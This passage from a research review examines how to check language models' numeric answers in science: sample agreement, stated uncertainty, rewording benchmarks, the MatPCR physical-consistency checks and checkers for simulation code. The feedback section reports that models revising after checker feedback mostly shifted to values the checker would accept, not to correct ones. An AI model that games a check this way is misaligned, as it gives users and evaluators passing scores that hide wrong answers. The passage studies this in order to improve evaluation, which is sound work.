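The likely reason is that the detector treats numbers as text. Suppose the reference value is −1.85 eV per atom and eight samples give −1.82, −1.83 and so on through −1.89. No value appears twice, so the detector flags the answer. But the study's database check allows an error of 0.15 eV per atom, and all eight samples are well within that.

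A separate comparison on stored answers supports this explanation. It included a semantic-entropy detector, which groups samples with the same meaning before calculating their entropy. In the table, recall is the share of wrong answers that a detector flagged, and a space group is a label for a crystal's symmetry.

| Quantity | Wrong answers | Sample agreement: precision / recall | Semantic entropy: precision / recall |
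|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 22% | 40% / 85% | 31% / 93% |
| Formation energy | 31% | 36% / 67% | 51% / 57% |
| Space group | 6% | 17% / 17% | 27% / 20% |

For formation energies, the simple detector's precision was barely above the 31% expected from random flags. Grouping near-duplicate values raised it to 51%, but the detector then missed more errors. For molecular formulas, where two answers either match or don't, the simple detector was nearly twice as precise as random flags.

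Wrong formulas for obscure compounds usually varied between samples, and the detector caught 86% of them. Polat and colleagues had expected it to miss these errors, assuming that a model would repeat the same invented formula. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports a different pattern, so how often errors repeat seems to depend on the type of question.

Adding the sampling detector raised the share of wrong formation energies that the system caught from 19% to about 94%, but the final answers became no more accurate. The database check supplies the correct value when it flags an error, whereas the sampling detector only prompts the model to try again, and just 46% of the regenerated answers were correct. Ranking eight samples and keeping the best one worked better, cutting the error rate for formation energies from 31% to 21%, so a correct value is often among samples that disagree.

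When a model repeatedly gives the same number under the same settings, random variation is an unlikely cause of any error, but every run could still share the same error. Disagreement shows that some of the answers are at least slightly wrong, but not that any particular one is wrong by enough to matter. To judge that, a detector has to compare the spread of the answers with the error that the user can tolerate.

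### Asking the model for its uncertainty

Another option is to ask the model how uncertain it is. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) did this with seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, in *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*. The models received between 30 and 1,000 molecules with known values of a property, then predicted that property for 150 others. With each prediction they gave a standard deviation, which should be large when the prediction is likely to be far off. The researchers asked every question three times so they could also measure the spread of the three predictions.

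The models were tested to see whether they might have memorised the answers. For three of the four datasets, none of the test molecules appeared in seven open collections of training text, and no model could reproduce the published values more often than expected by chance. For the fourth, a well-known set of solubilities called ESOL, about a third of the test molecules appeared in those collections, and six of the seven models seemed to recall published values.

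On the three clean datasets, the rank correlation between stated uncertainty and actual error was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and never above 0.46. This is weak, but about as strong as the correlation for conventional statistical models trained on the same molecules. The stated uncertainty still has some practical use, since on a dataset of antiviral drug candidates, keeping only the half of the predictions with the smallest stated uncertainty typically lowered the error by 16% to 32%.

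The spread of the three predictions was usually a worse guide to the errors than the stated uncertainty, ranking them better in only 8 of 126 combinations of clean dataset, model and number of examples. Three predictions are too few to estimate a spread well, so more repeats might have narrowed the gap.

On ESOL, the spread did better than the stated uncertainty in 24 of 42 combinations. With the largest number of examples, the spread's correlation with the error was 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 0.40 for the stated uncertainty. The model gave three identical predictions for 38% of the molecules whose values at least one model had recalled, but for only 18% of those that none had. Repeat agreement is thus a better sign of accuracy when a model remembers a value than when it has to estimate one. A benchmark built on well-known values could therefore overstate how useful repeat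 agreement is.

### The same quantity in another form

Repeating a question word for word can't reveal an error that depends on the wording. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tests for such errors by changing how the numbers in a problem are written. The benchmark has 3,600 short word problems about lengths, volumes, distances and speeds. A program generated a plain version and at least one rewritten version of each problem, 8,600 prompts in total. It calculated the answers using exact fractions, so all versions of a problem have exactly the same answer.

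There are five kinds of rewriting, with 1,000 pairs of plain and rewritten problems for each:

- decimals become fractions, such as 0.5 and 1/2
- large whole numbers change to scientific notation, such as 8230 and 8.23 × 10³
- decimals become percentages, such as 0.25 and 25%
- digits become words, such as 12 and twelve
- quantities change to a smaller unit, such as 2 metres and 200 centimetres, while the question still asks for the answer in the original unit

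Atta-Duncan ran five open-weight (downloadable) models at temperature 0: Qwen3.5-4B, 4-bit and 8-bit compressed versions of Qwen3.5-9B, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral Small 4.

Of the 4,260 apparent failures on problems in scientific notation, 4,017 (94%) came from errors in extracting the number from the output, not in calculating it. Measured accuracy on these problems was between 0.5% and 34.7%, although the same systems solved almost all of the plain versions. The prompt asked only for a number and a unit, but the scoring program could read 1.494e4 and not 1.494 × 10^4. Atta-Duncan audited the rejected outputs with a fixed set of rules that converted common ways of writing a number into a readable form. This recovered between 638 and 991 correct answers per system.

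The following table shows the post-audit drop in each system's accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem was rewritten. A negative number means the system did better on the rewritten version.

| System | Scientific notation | Smaller unit | Fraction | Percentage | Number words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.5* | −0.3 | 7.2* | −0.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | 9.6* | −0.4 | 6.1* | 1.4* | 0 |
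| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | 11.3* | −0.2 | 8.0* | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.9 | 2.6* | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0 | 28.1* | 9.3* | 0.2 | −0.3 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference on McNemar's test, corrected for five comparisons per system. The test uses only pairs in which the system got exactly one version right. If the form of the number made no difference, that version should be the plain one in about half of these pairs. With fractions, Mistral got only the plain version right in 119 pairs and only the rewritten version right in 26. The probability of a split at least this uneven arising by chance is about 8 in 10¹⁵ after the correction.

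The losses of 9.6 and 11.3 points on scientific notation come mainly from unfinished solutions, not calculation errors. The Qwen models wrote longer solutions to these problems and sometimes reached the output length limit before giving an answer. Unfinished solutions account for 208 of the 243 failures that remained across all five systems. Excluding these, the two versions of Qwen3.5-9B were right 98.6% and 99.6% of the time.

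Mistral made real errors with units. In one problem, it had to find the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. It correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres, then answered "3630 meters" instead of 36.3. Of its 301 wrong answers to problems with smaller units, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. The scoring program could read these answers, so a check on format alone would have accepted them. Most of the errors came from two of the four types of problem tested, so the 28-point loss may not apply to unit conversion in general.

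Mistral's results on percentages show most clearly that individual answers can change while average accuracy stays nearly the same. It solved 91.6% of the plain versions and 91.4% of the rewritten ones, but it got only the plain version right in 44 pairs and only the rewritten version right in 42. Changing the form of the number changed whether the answer was right in 86 of 1,000 pairs. The two accuracy figures don't show this because they only set limits on how often both answers in a pair are right.

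All five systems answered between 96.9% and 99.6% of the plain versions correctly, but they got every version right for between 84.8% and 98.1% of problems. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since a problem with more versions offers more chances to fail. A system gave the same wrong answer to every version in at most 0.28% of problems, so agreement across versions was much stronger evidence of a correct answer here than for band gaps. These problems supply all the necessary information, so most errors are slips, which rarely produce the same wrong answer twice.

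Disagreement was much less informative. In a further experiment on 120 of the problems, Atta-Duncan compared three answers to differently written versions of each problem and took the majority answer. The three answers differed in 122 of 1,200 cases, but the final answer was right in 121 of those. When only the wording changed and the numbers stayed the same, the answers differed in 15 cases. Disagreement could reveal almost no errors because the systems made so few on these problems.

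This is direct evidence about numeric answers but not about scientific knowledge, because the problems are artificial and need only simple arithmetic. All five systems are also compressed models, much weaker than the best available in late 2026.

### Correctness and consistency across prompts

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) call the pattern in Mistral's percentage results prompt multiplicity: different prompts lead to similar average accuracy but different answers to individual questions. They measure it with ambiguity and self-consistency. Ambiguity is the share of questions on which at least two prompts produce different answers. Their self-consistency is the probability that two randomly chosen prompts produce the same answer to a given question. Since the prompts differ, self-consistency here is a form of cross-question consistency rather than repeat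 agreement.

The measures can give different impressions of the same answers. If nine out of ten prompts lead to the same answer and one leads to a different answer, the question counts fully towards ambiguity, even though two prompts drawn at random agree 82% of the time. Ambiguity can rise but not fall as researchers add prompts, so two ambiguity figures are comparable only if they come from the same number of prompts.

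Ganesh and colleagues treat an answer as stable if its self-consistency is at least 0.8. They sort questions into three groups: stable and correct, stable and wrong, and unstable. They count an unstable answer as randomness even if the benchmark's usual prompt happens to produce the correct answer.

They tested 16 models on eight benchmarks. On Med-HALT, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, they changed only the order of the options. Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct had nearly the same average accuracy, 34.8% and 34.6%, and neither figure varied by more than about half a percentage point between prompts. But Llama2-13B-Chat changed its answer to 60.5% of the questions, and Llama3-8B-Instruct to only 31.0%. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a user would see many contradictions from Llama2-13B-Chat, while Llama3-8B-Instruct would more often repeat the same mistake.

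The study also compared four methods of detecting hallucinations, including one based on agreement between samples. Across three benchmarks, the average detection scores of stable and unstable answers differed significantly in 11 of 12 tests, and those of right and wrong answers differed significantly in 6 of 12. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that such methods "detect consistency, not correctness", but their results support the weaker claim that the methods detect consistency more reliably than correctness.

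Average accuracy can change when questions are reworded. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models five paraphrases of each question from six multiple-choice benchmarks. The ranking of the models stayed fairly stable, but their scores fell, possibly because the models had seen the original wording in training.

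None of these benchmarks has free-form numeric answers. To apply the definitions to densities or energies, researchers would have to decide how close two numbers must be to count as the same answer.

### Comparing answers of equal correctness

A more accurate model will usually be more consistent too, because correct answers to the same question agree with each other. A method that improves both may therefore have improved consistency only by making more answers correct. To separate the two effects, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, asked models for the same facts in different languages and sorted each pair of answers by whether both, one or neither was right. They then compared consistency only within each group.

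An invented example shows how this works.

| Pair of answers | Share of pairs, old method | Share of these that match | Share of pairs, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50% | 100% | 70% |
| One right | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 30% | 40% | 20% |

Under the old method, the answers match in 50% + 0% + 12% = 62% of pairs. If the new method changes only how often answers are right, the share of matching pairs within each group stays the same, and the expected total is 70% + 0% + 8% = 78%. If observed consistency is also 78%, accuracy would explain the whole improvement. If it is 82%, something other than accuracy must explain the extra 4 points.

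Diskind and colleagues used this test on methods that have a model reason in other languages before answering. The method that combined reasoning in many languages was 6 percentage points more consistent than its accuracy predicted, relative to answering directly in the question's language. A simpler method, in which the model chose one language to reason in, was 4.3 points more consistent than predicted. Both effects were significant in statistical tests that control for correctness.

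The extra consistency may not be an improvement. If each question has only one right answer, two right answers always match and a right answer never matches a wrong one. Extra agreement can then come only from pairs of wrong answers. In the invented example, the share of such pairs that match would have to rise from 40% to 60%. The model would be more predictable, but users would see fewer of the contradictions that might have alerted them to an error. In practice, another language model judged whether the answers matched, so loose judgements may also explain some of the effect.

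This control needs to be finer for numeric answers. With a tolerance of 10% and a reference value of 19.4 grams per cubic centimetre, 17.5 and 21.3 are both right, even though 21.3 is more than 20% larger than 17.5. But 17.4 is wrong, although it is almost identical to 17.5. Sorting pairs by the size of both errors would work better than sorting them into right and wrong. Otherwise a model with smaller errors would tend to look more consistent because its answers have less room to differ. If every answer is within 5% of the reference value, no two can differ by more than 10% of that value.

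### Chemical notations and related quantities

Chemistry questions are well suited to testing rewording because the same molecule can be written in several correct ways. For example, ethanol can be written as either CCO or OCC in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text. Its molar mass is 46.07 grams per mole whichever form the question uses.

There is evidence that notation affects models' answers. *Same molecule, Different Knowledge* (2026) examines why a model can recall a fact about a molecule when given one of its names but not another. It also cites a 2025 study in which models made inconsistent predictions from SMILES strings and the equivalent systematic chemical names. Training the models to be consistent only partly fixed this.

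Some of these failures may arise because the model fails to match two names for the same molecule. In *ChemInsight* (2026), models translated common names into systematic names with 44.5% to 78.8% accuracy, and into SMILES with 29.4% to 56.6% accuracy. But notation does not always have a large effect. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantial overlap between the molecules that models could name from a standard SMILES string and from a randomly reordered one. Both results concern names, so they do not show how much a model's numeric answers would differ when the same molecule is written in different ways.

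There is even less evidence on whether models' numeric answers about related quantities are consistent. No published study seems to have measured how often language models give consistent answers when asked separately for the mass, volume and density of the same object.

The closest evidence comes from 52 tasks in the grounded-verification study, half of which asked for a molar mass that depends on a molecular formula. In 12% of the molar-mass cases, an error in the formula carried through to the final answer. Polat and colleagues then added a program that calculated the required quantity from verified data and gave the model that value if its answer was different. Accuracy rose from 86% to 95% on the molar-mass tasks and from 83% to 90% across all 52 tasks, with most of the overall gain coming from Qwen3-235B. Checking a derived quantity can therefore help, but the program compared the model's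 answer with verified data, not with the formula the model had given, so the study didn't measure how often the model's own answers contradicted each other.

Researchers could measure inconsistency without running new experiments, because the models' replies in the xCrysAlloys study already include an atom count, a volume and a density for the same particle.

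## Scoring accuracy and physical consistency on the same answers

The most direct way to test whether consistency adds information beyond accuracy is to score the same answers for both. Kurban and colleagues did this with MatPCR, a 2026 benchmark of questions about diffraction patterns, microscope images, spectra and crystal structures. The two scores disagreed on 22.2% of answers on average. Most of this disagreement follows from how the researchers defined the scores, though they take it as confirmation that consistency differs from accuracy.

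### Six checks and one rate

MatPCR has six constraint types, each with its own checker.

| Constraint type | What the model states | What the checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Diffraction | The angle of a peak | An angle more than 0.5° from every true peak |
| Microscopy | The size of a feature | A size larger than the whole image |
| Spectra | The position of a peak | A position with no clear peak within 5 cm⁻¹ |
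| Stability | Stable or unstable | A mismatch with the calculated energy |
| Metallicity | Metallic or not | A mismatch with the calculated band gap |
| Magnetism | Magnetic or not, and how strongly | A mismatch with the calculated magnetisation, or a strength off by more than a factor of ten |

The diffraction checker relies on Bragg's law,

λ = 2d sin θ

where λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d is the distance between neighbouring layers of atoms, and 2θ is the angle through which the layers deflect the beam. In gold, the layers behind the first peak are 2.355 Å apart. A standard copper source has a wavelength of 1.5406 Å, so sin θ is 0.327 and the peak appears at 38.19°. The next peak is at 44.39°, which means that a peak at 41° can't come from gold.

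The spectra are Raman spectra, which show how a sample changes the wavelength of laser light. The calculated values for the last three types come from the Materials Project, a public database of DFT results.

The Physical-Consistency Rate (PCR) summarises the checks:

PCR = checkable answers with no violation / all checkable answers

Kurban and colleagues present PCR as a score for a model's whole chain of reasoning. If a reply contained several claims, one violation would make the whole reply inconsistent, but in MatPCR a reply contains at most one checkable claim.

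The benchmark is called label-free because nobody has to write an answer key by hand, but five of the six checkers still compare the answer with a reference value or a known set of peaks. For stability, metallicity and magnetism, PCR is accuracy measured against the Materials Project, with some tolerance. Only the microscopy checker doesn't need the right answer, because the image's width can be calculated from the scale bar.

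### Results for nine models

Kurban and colleagues tested nine models on up to 90 questions of each type. All nine are older than the best models of late 2026.

| Model | Overall PCR | Microscopy | Diffraction | Three database types | Spectra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.774 | 0.951 | 0.797 | 0.694 | 0.833 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.770 | 0.915 | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.764 |
| GPT-4o | 0.687 | 0.954 | 0.625 | 0.717 | 0.068 |
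| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.656 | 0.977 | 0.547 | 0.736 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.655 | 0.954 | 0.578 | 0.714 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.622 | 1.000 | 0.517 | 0.641 | 0.278 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.579 | 0.885 | 0.578 | 0.639 | 0.092 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.565 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.685 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.555 | 0.802 | 0.468 | 0.642 | 0.133 |

Neither explicit reasoning nor a higher price tier reliably raised the rate. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reasons before it answers, scored only slightly higher than the version that doesn't, and their confidence intervals overlap. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, did no better overall than Terra, one tier below.

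GPT-5.6 Terra clearly improved on GPT-4o only at reading plots. On the four types other than diffraction and spectra, Terra's pooled rate is 0.754 and GPT-4o's is 0.776. Many of the violations are also plot-reading errors rather than physics errors. Of 78 diffraction violations that a human reviewer confirmed, 70.5% came from misreading the gridlines or the axis scale.

Missing answers affect the ranking, as parse failures did in *SCALAR*. Only 44 of GPT-4o's 90 replies about spectra contained a checkable claim, and only three of those passed. Because this was its worst subject, leaving out the other 46 replies raised its overall PCR. If those 46 had passed at the same rate, its overall PCR would have been about 0.63, below that of both Claude models. This is plausible because in a small test with a reworded prompt, all 15 of GPT-4o's replies were checkable and only one passed.

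### Where accuracy and consistency disagree

To compare physical consistency with accuracy, Kurban and colleagues collected 920 answers from four models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The questions covered diffraction, spectra and stability. The researchers left out microscopy because they had no independent measure of the true feature sizes, so the comparison omits the microscopy checker, the only one that needs no reference value.

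Every answer is either right or wrong, and either consistent or inconsistent, which gives four combinations. A diffraction answer is right if it is within 0.1° of the nearest true peak. Possible answers for gold's peak at 38.19° would be classified as follows.

| | Consistent (within 0.5°) | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Right (within 0.1°) | 38.2° | impossible |
| Wrong | 38.5° | 41.0° |

In diffraction, the checker cannot find errors that accuracy misses, because any angle close enough to a true peak to count as right (within 0.1°) is also close enough to count as consistent (within 0.5°). The two scores disagree only on answers between 0.1° and 0.5° from a peak, which are wrong but consistent. For one model, 36 of 62 answers were in this group, so the checker missed at least 58% of that model's wrong answers. PCR is therefore a more lenient accuracy score here, and how lenient it is affects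 the ranking. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better than the commercial models taken together at a tolerance of 0.25°, but worse at 1°.

The diffraction check is also easier to pass for crystals with more peaks. Gold has five peaks between 20° and 90°, so a random angle in that range has a 7% chance of being within 0.5° of one. For a crystal with 40 well-separated peaks in that range, the chance would be 57%.

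The stability disagreement comes from two definitions of "stable". Both use a material's energy above the convex hull, which is how far its energy exceeds that of the lowest-energy combination of competing phases with the same composition. The Materials Project labels a material stable only if this energy is zero. Kurban and colleagues use that label to measure accuracy, but their checker also accepts "stable" for materials up to 0.05 eV per atom above the hull. Both definitions are reasonable. Diamond, for example, is about 0.03 eV per atom less stable than graphite under ordinary conditions, so it is unstable in the strict sense, but it lasts indefinitely in practice.

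A model's answer has no effect on whether its accuracy and consistency scores disagree, because it can answer only "stable" or "unstable". If the label and the checker's threshold classify a material the same way, a right answer is also consistent and a wrong answer is also inconsistent. If they classify it differently, either answer satisfies one and fails the other. The label and the threshold differed on 19.0% of a random sample of 3,000 materials. The models' disagreement rates ranged from 18.0% to 27.8%, and this variation can only reflect which materials were in each model's sample.

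For spectra, where accuracy requires an answer within 2 cm⁻¹ of a measured peak, the two scores disagreed on only 4.2% to 11.2% of answers. Most answers were wrong by both standards. An earlier version of the spectra checker produced much more disagreement, and correcting it lowered the main result, the average disagreement over all three types, from 41.8% to 22.2%.

The published ranges imply that diffraction and stability account for at least 85% of the average disagreement. The disagreement reflects a difference between two tolerances in diffraction and between two definitions in stability, so neither case shows that the checker found physical errors in accurate answers. The checkers can still find some wrong answers without a hand-written key, which is useful when there are too many answers for people to grade.

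### A failure that both scores hide

In the same experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's raw accuracy of 90% concealed a clear failure. The model called all but one of the 90 materials unstable, so it correctly classified 81 of the 82 unstable materials (98.8%) but none of the 8 stable ones. Its raw accuracy was high because most of the sample was unstable.

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each class, so it reveals when a model does well on only one of them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 98.8% on one class and 0% on the other, which gives a balanced accuracy of 49.4%, about what guessing would achieve. Comparing PCR with the stability rates from the main test shows that PCR does not reveal this problem.

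| Model | Balanced accuracy | Stability PCR, main test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.971 | 0.756 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.494 | 0.744 |
| GPT-4o | 0.476 | 0.800 |

GPT-4o had the highest stability PCR of all nine models and the lowest balanced accuracy of these four. The two columns come from separate samples, and each model's balanced accuracy depends on only five to eight stable materials, so the exact figures are uncertain. Balanced accuracy exposed a failure that the physical check did not, because a model that always answers "unstable" gets nearly as high a PCR as one that applies the strict definition perfectly. Roughly 7% of the materials are strictly stable, and another 19% are close enough to the hull for the checker to count them as stable, so the first model would pass about 74% of the time and the second about 81%.

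### Errors behind a right answer

A correct answer satisfies every valid constraint, so a sound check on that number alone cannot find an error. A check can add information if it covers something the accuracy score doesn't cover, such as the steps that led to the answer.

Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, tested steps of this kind in symbolic mathematics with a program that picks out equations as a model writes them and compares the numerical values of the two sides. One model, Qwen3-30B, got 37.6% of its final answers wrong when it worked without interruption, but the program found a failed equation in 53% to 55% of its solutions. At least 15% of the solutions must therefore have contained a flagged equation and still reached the right result. Some of these were probably false alarms, because the program checks each equation without the problem's assumptions.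 In others, the model may have corrected its own mistake. All these solutions get the same final accuracy score as flawless ones. The program also missed many wrong answers, flagging only 22% to 72% of them, depending on the model.

A check can also cover situations for which nobody has data. In *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that predict the stress in rubber, brain tissue or skin when it deforms. The programs were at least as accurate as expert-designed ones. The researchers also tested the programs against nine physical constraints, such as the rule that rotating a sample must not change its stored energy, over many deformations that were not in the measurements. Claude Opus 4.7's programs met every constraint in 90% of cases, and Kimi K2.5's in 47%. Such a test can prove that a program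 violates a constraint, but a pass shows only that the program had no violations in the sampled deformations.

*Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) reports that neural networks that simulate motion approximated the paths of objects but violated conservation of energy. Similarly, the lake-temperature networks had low errors but made physically impossible predictions.

### Simulation code

Computer simulations allow a stricter comparison, because a program can check the equations in the code and researchers can then run the code to measure the error in the result. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, did this for MOOSE, an open-source program that simulates processes such as heat flow and the deformation of solids. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash to write input files for 220 problems described in ordinary technical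 language. Their checker reads the equations, coefficients and boundary conditions from each file and compares them with an expert's version, so it needs an expert's statement of the problem but not the solution.

Between 41% and 60% of the files that ran had at least one violation. The problem persists in newer models, with violations in 68% of the GPT-6 Sol files that ran.

To find out whether the violations mattered, Song and colleagues ran the three models' files for 98 of the problems and compared the results with those of the expert files. They counted an error of more than 1% as a real difference. The table covers the 111 files that produced comparable results and received a clear verdict from the checker.

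| Checker's verdict | Error of 1% or less | Error above 1% |
|---|---|---|
| At least one violation | 7 | 56 |
| No violation | 42 | 6 |

The two measures agree on 88% of the files. The median error was 193% for files with a violation and 0.004% for files without one. This is strong evidence that such violations usually cause wrong results, though it excludes the many files that failed to run or whose results could not be compared.

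Two of the 63 files with violations still matched the expert result to within one part in a million. One was a false alarm, because the model had rewritten the equation for an elastic bar as an equivalent diffusion equation that the checker did not recognise. In the other, the model had mistakenly set the diffusivity, which controls how fast a substance spreads, through a parameter that MOOSE ignores. This did not affect the result because the concentration was the same everywhere, so nothing would have spread at any diffusivity. The checker found an error that scoring accuracy missed, but in only one of the 111 files.

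Six of the 48 files without violations still gave results off by more than 1%. Four were off by 1% to 3%. The other two were off by about 100%, although their equations were correct. Simulations divide space into a mesh of small cells, and in these two problems the cells were too large to capture a thin layer in which the solution changes rapidly. The expert's mesh was also too coarse, so the reference values were unreliable.

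The checker has few exceptions partly because Song and colleagues adjusted it after looking at violations with small errors. They added a rule to ignore the starting guess in problems that do not change over time. Without that rule, five of 66 files with violations would have matched the expert result, instead of two of 63.

### Using violations as feedback

If violations usually indicate errors, telling a model about them might help it find the right answer. Kurban and colleagues tested this with the same four models from their accuracy comparison. Their system shows the model any violation and asks it to revise its answer, stopping when the answer passes or after two rounds. They limited the test to diffraction and spectra because feedback on the other types would reveal too much about the answer. For example, a message about a scale bar would contain the conversion factor, and a model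 told that "stable" had failed would have only one alternative.

PCR rose for all four models, by 10 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 16 for GPT-4o and 27 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In two control experiments, the researchers asked the models to double-check or reconsider their answers without giving them any information from the checker. The published rates imply the following totals.

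| Instruction | Answers that failed at first | Of these, passed after revision | Passed at first but failed after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise in response to the violation | 323 | 89 (28%) | 0 |
| Double-check the answer | 353 | 29 (8%) | 34 |
| Reconsider the answer | 361 | 15 (4%) | 24 |

Kurban and colleagues emphasise that feedback never made a consistent answer inconsistent. The procedure guarantees this, because the models revise only answers that have failed the consistency check. In the controls, the models had to reconsider every answer and could make a consistent one inconsistent. A fairer comparison is the share of failed answers that later passed, which was still much higher with feedback than in the controls.

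Accuracy remained low after revision, with 29.8% of the diffraction answers and 9.9% of the spectra answers correct. In total, 104 of the 545 answers were correct but 311 passed the checker, so at least 67% of the passing answers were wrong. Kurban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly moved to values the checker would accept rather than to the correct ones. For gold, an example would be replacing 41.0° with 38.5°.

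This conclusion is plausible, but the figures do not establish it. The final accuracy includes the 222 answers that passed initially and were never revised, and the researchers do not report accuracy before the feedback. If the 89 repaired answers were right as often as passing answers overall, at most about 30 would be right. Most repairs would then have led to wrong values, as the researchers say, but overall accuracy could still have risen by up to five percentage points. Comparing each answer's accuracy before and after revision would settle the question.

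Kurban and colleagues suggest that their checkers could supply a reward for training models on materials questions. With tolerances this wide, the checkers would often reward wrong answers.

Feedback improves accuracy more clearly when a wrong answer is less likely to pass the check. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models had to prove claims about whether two programs are equivalent. A proof counted as correct if a verifier accepted it, so passing the check was the same as being correct. Feedback from the verifier raised the share of correct proofs from 56.4% to 79.7%.

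Elimelech and colleagues' mathematical checker is between these extremes, because an equation can be true without helping to solve the problem. When an equation failed the check, the program identified it to the model and let the model continue from there. Final accuracy rose by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points. The improvement was 6.0 to 10.2 points among solutions with a flagged equation and close to zero among the rest.

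Some models can't use feedback even when it is correct. In *ReFlect* (2026), reflection after a failed check led to a right final answer in only 5% to 16% of cases, and the form of the feedback made little difference.

Feedback can also make answers worse if the checker compares them with the wrong standard. Song and colleagues had each model describe the simulation problem as it understood it, then used the checker to report where the model's code departed from that description. With this feedback, code from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna ended up less faithful to the expert's version than when the models reviewed it themselves. In 28 of the 35 cases where GPT-5.4 mini's code got worse, the model had removed a reported violation and introduced a real one, because its description of the problem was wrong. When the models and the checker used the expert's description instead, the checker's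 report improved the code more than self-review did for all four models tested.

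## How often the automatic checks are wrong

A checker can flag a violation where there is none (a false alarm) or miss a real one. Both mistakes change a benchmark's reported score. The people who build checkers therefore test them, and published tests have revealed faults large enough to change some headline results.

### Planted violations and human review

Kurban and colleagues tested MatPCR's six checkers in two ways. They planted violations in real reference data at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, and every checker found all of them. They also had one person judge whether each of a set of flagged answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite contained a real violation. A checker's precision is the share of its reviewed answers that did.

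| Checker | Flagged answers reviewed | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Diffraction | 101 | 77.2% |
| Microscopy | 105 | 88.6% |
| Magnetism | 115 | 92.2% |
| Spectra, revised version | 495 | 92.7% |
| Metallicity | 114 | 94.7% |
| Stability | 107 | 95.3% |

The perfect score on planted violations is weak evidence of how well the checkers catch real ones, because a checker can find only the kind of violation its rule covers. The microscopy checker rejects a feature only if it is larger than the image. It found every planted violation, so every planted size must have been larger than the image. Suppose an image is 5 micrometres wide and a model reports a 200-nanometre particle as 2 micrometres. The answer is ten times too large, but the checker passes it. Planting more features larger than the image would not reveal that the checker misses such errors.

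Another MatPCR experiment shows that a detector trained on some kinds of error can fail on others. The researchers trained a small language model on the checkers' verdicts to predict violations from the text alone. They measured its AUC, the probability that it rates a random violation as more suspicious than a random clean answer, which is 0.5 for guessing. The model reached 0.850 on the constraint types it had trained on. When the researchers left one type out of the training and tested the model on that type, the AUC was between 0.44 and 0.58, and no result was reliably better than guessing. An earlier run had given 0.867 for magnetism, but the training and test sets had shared some materials. With that overlap removed, the figure fell to 0.503. The six checkers apply fixed rules instead of learned patterns, so this experiment doesn't measure their blind spots, but it is a reason not to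 assume that success on one kind of violation extends to others.

The 77.2% precision for diffraction depends on how strict the reviewer was. Of the 23 false alarms, 16 were angles within 1° of a true peak but outside the checker's tolerance of 0.5°. The reviewer accepted these, but the benchmark's accuracy test would count them as wrong because it allows only 0.1°. Adding them to the 78 confirmed violations means at least 94 of the 101 flagged answers were inaccurate, so a flagged answer is more likely to be wrong than the precision suggests.

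The precision figures are also less certain than they look. Nobody checked whether a second reviewer would agree with the first. The diffraction figure is based on only 101 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 68% to 84% from sampling error alone. The paper also contradicts itself about whether the stability, metallicity and magnetism reviews used the final checkers or took place before later corrections. The highest figures in the table may therefore describe checkers that the benchmark no longer uses.

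### How checker errors change the score

The effect of a checker's mistakes on PCR follows from counting the answers it flags. Let t be the share of answers with a real violation. Let d be the checker's recall, the share of real violations that it flags, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of clean answers that it flags. The checker then flags a share td + (1 − t)f of all answers, so

measured rate = 1 − td − (1 − t)f

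The true rate is 1 − t. Subtracting it gives the bias:

measured rate − true rate = t(1 − d) − (1 − t)f

Missed violations make a model look more consistent than it is, and false alarms make it look less consistent.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's measured PCR on diffraction was 0.50, so the checker flagged 50 of every 100 answers. At a precision of 77.2%, 38.6 of those flags are real violations and 11.4 are false alarms. If the checker missed nothing, the share of answers with real violations, t, is 0.386 and the true PCR is 0.614. The checker then wrongly flagged 11.4 of the 61.4 clean answers, a false-alarm rate of 18.6%, while 22.8% of its flags were false. The formula gives 0 − 0.614 × 0.186 = −0.114, which equals the measured PCR minus the true PCR.

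That correction assumes full recall, which the planted violations do not establish. For any recall,

true rate = 1 − precision × (1 − measured rate) / recall

| Recall | True rate, if the measured rate is 0.50 and precision is 77.2% |
|---|---|
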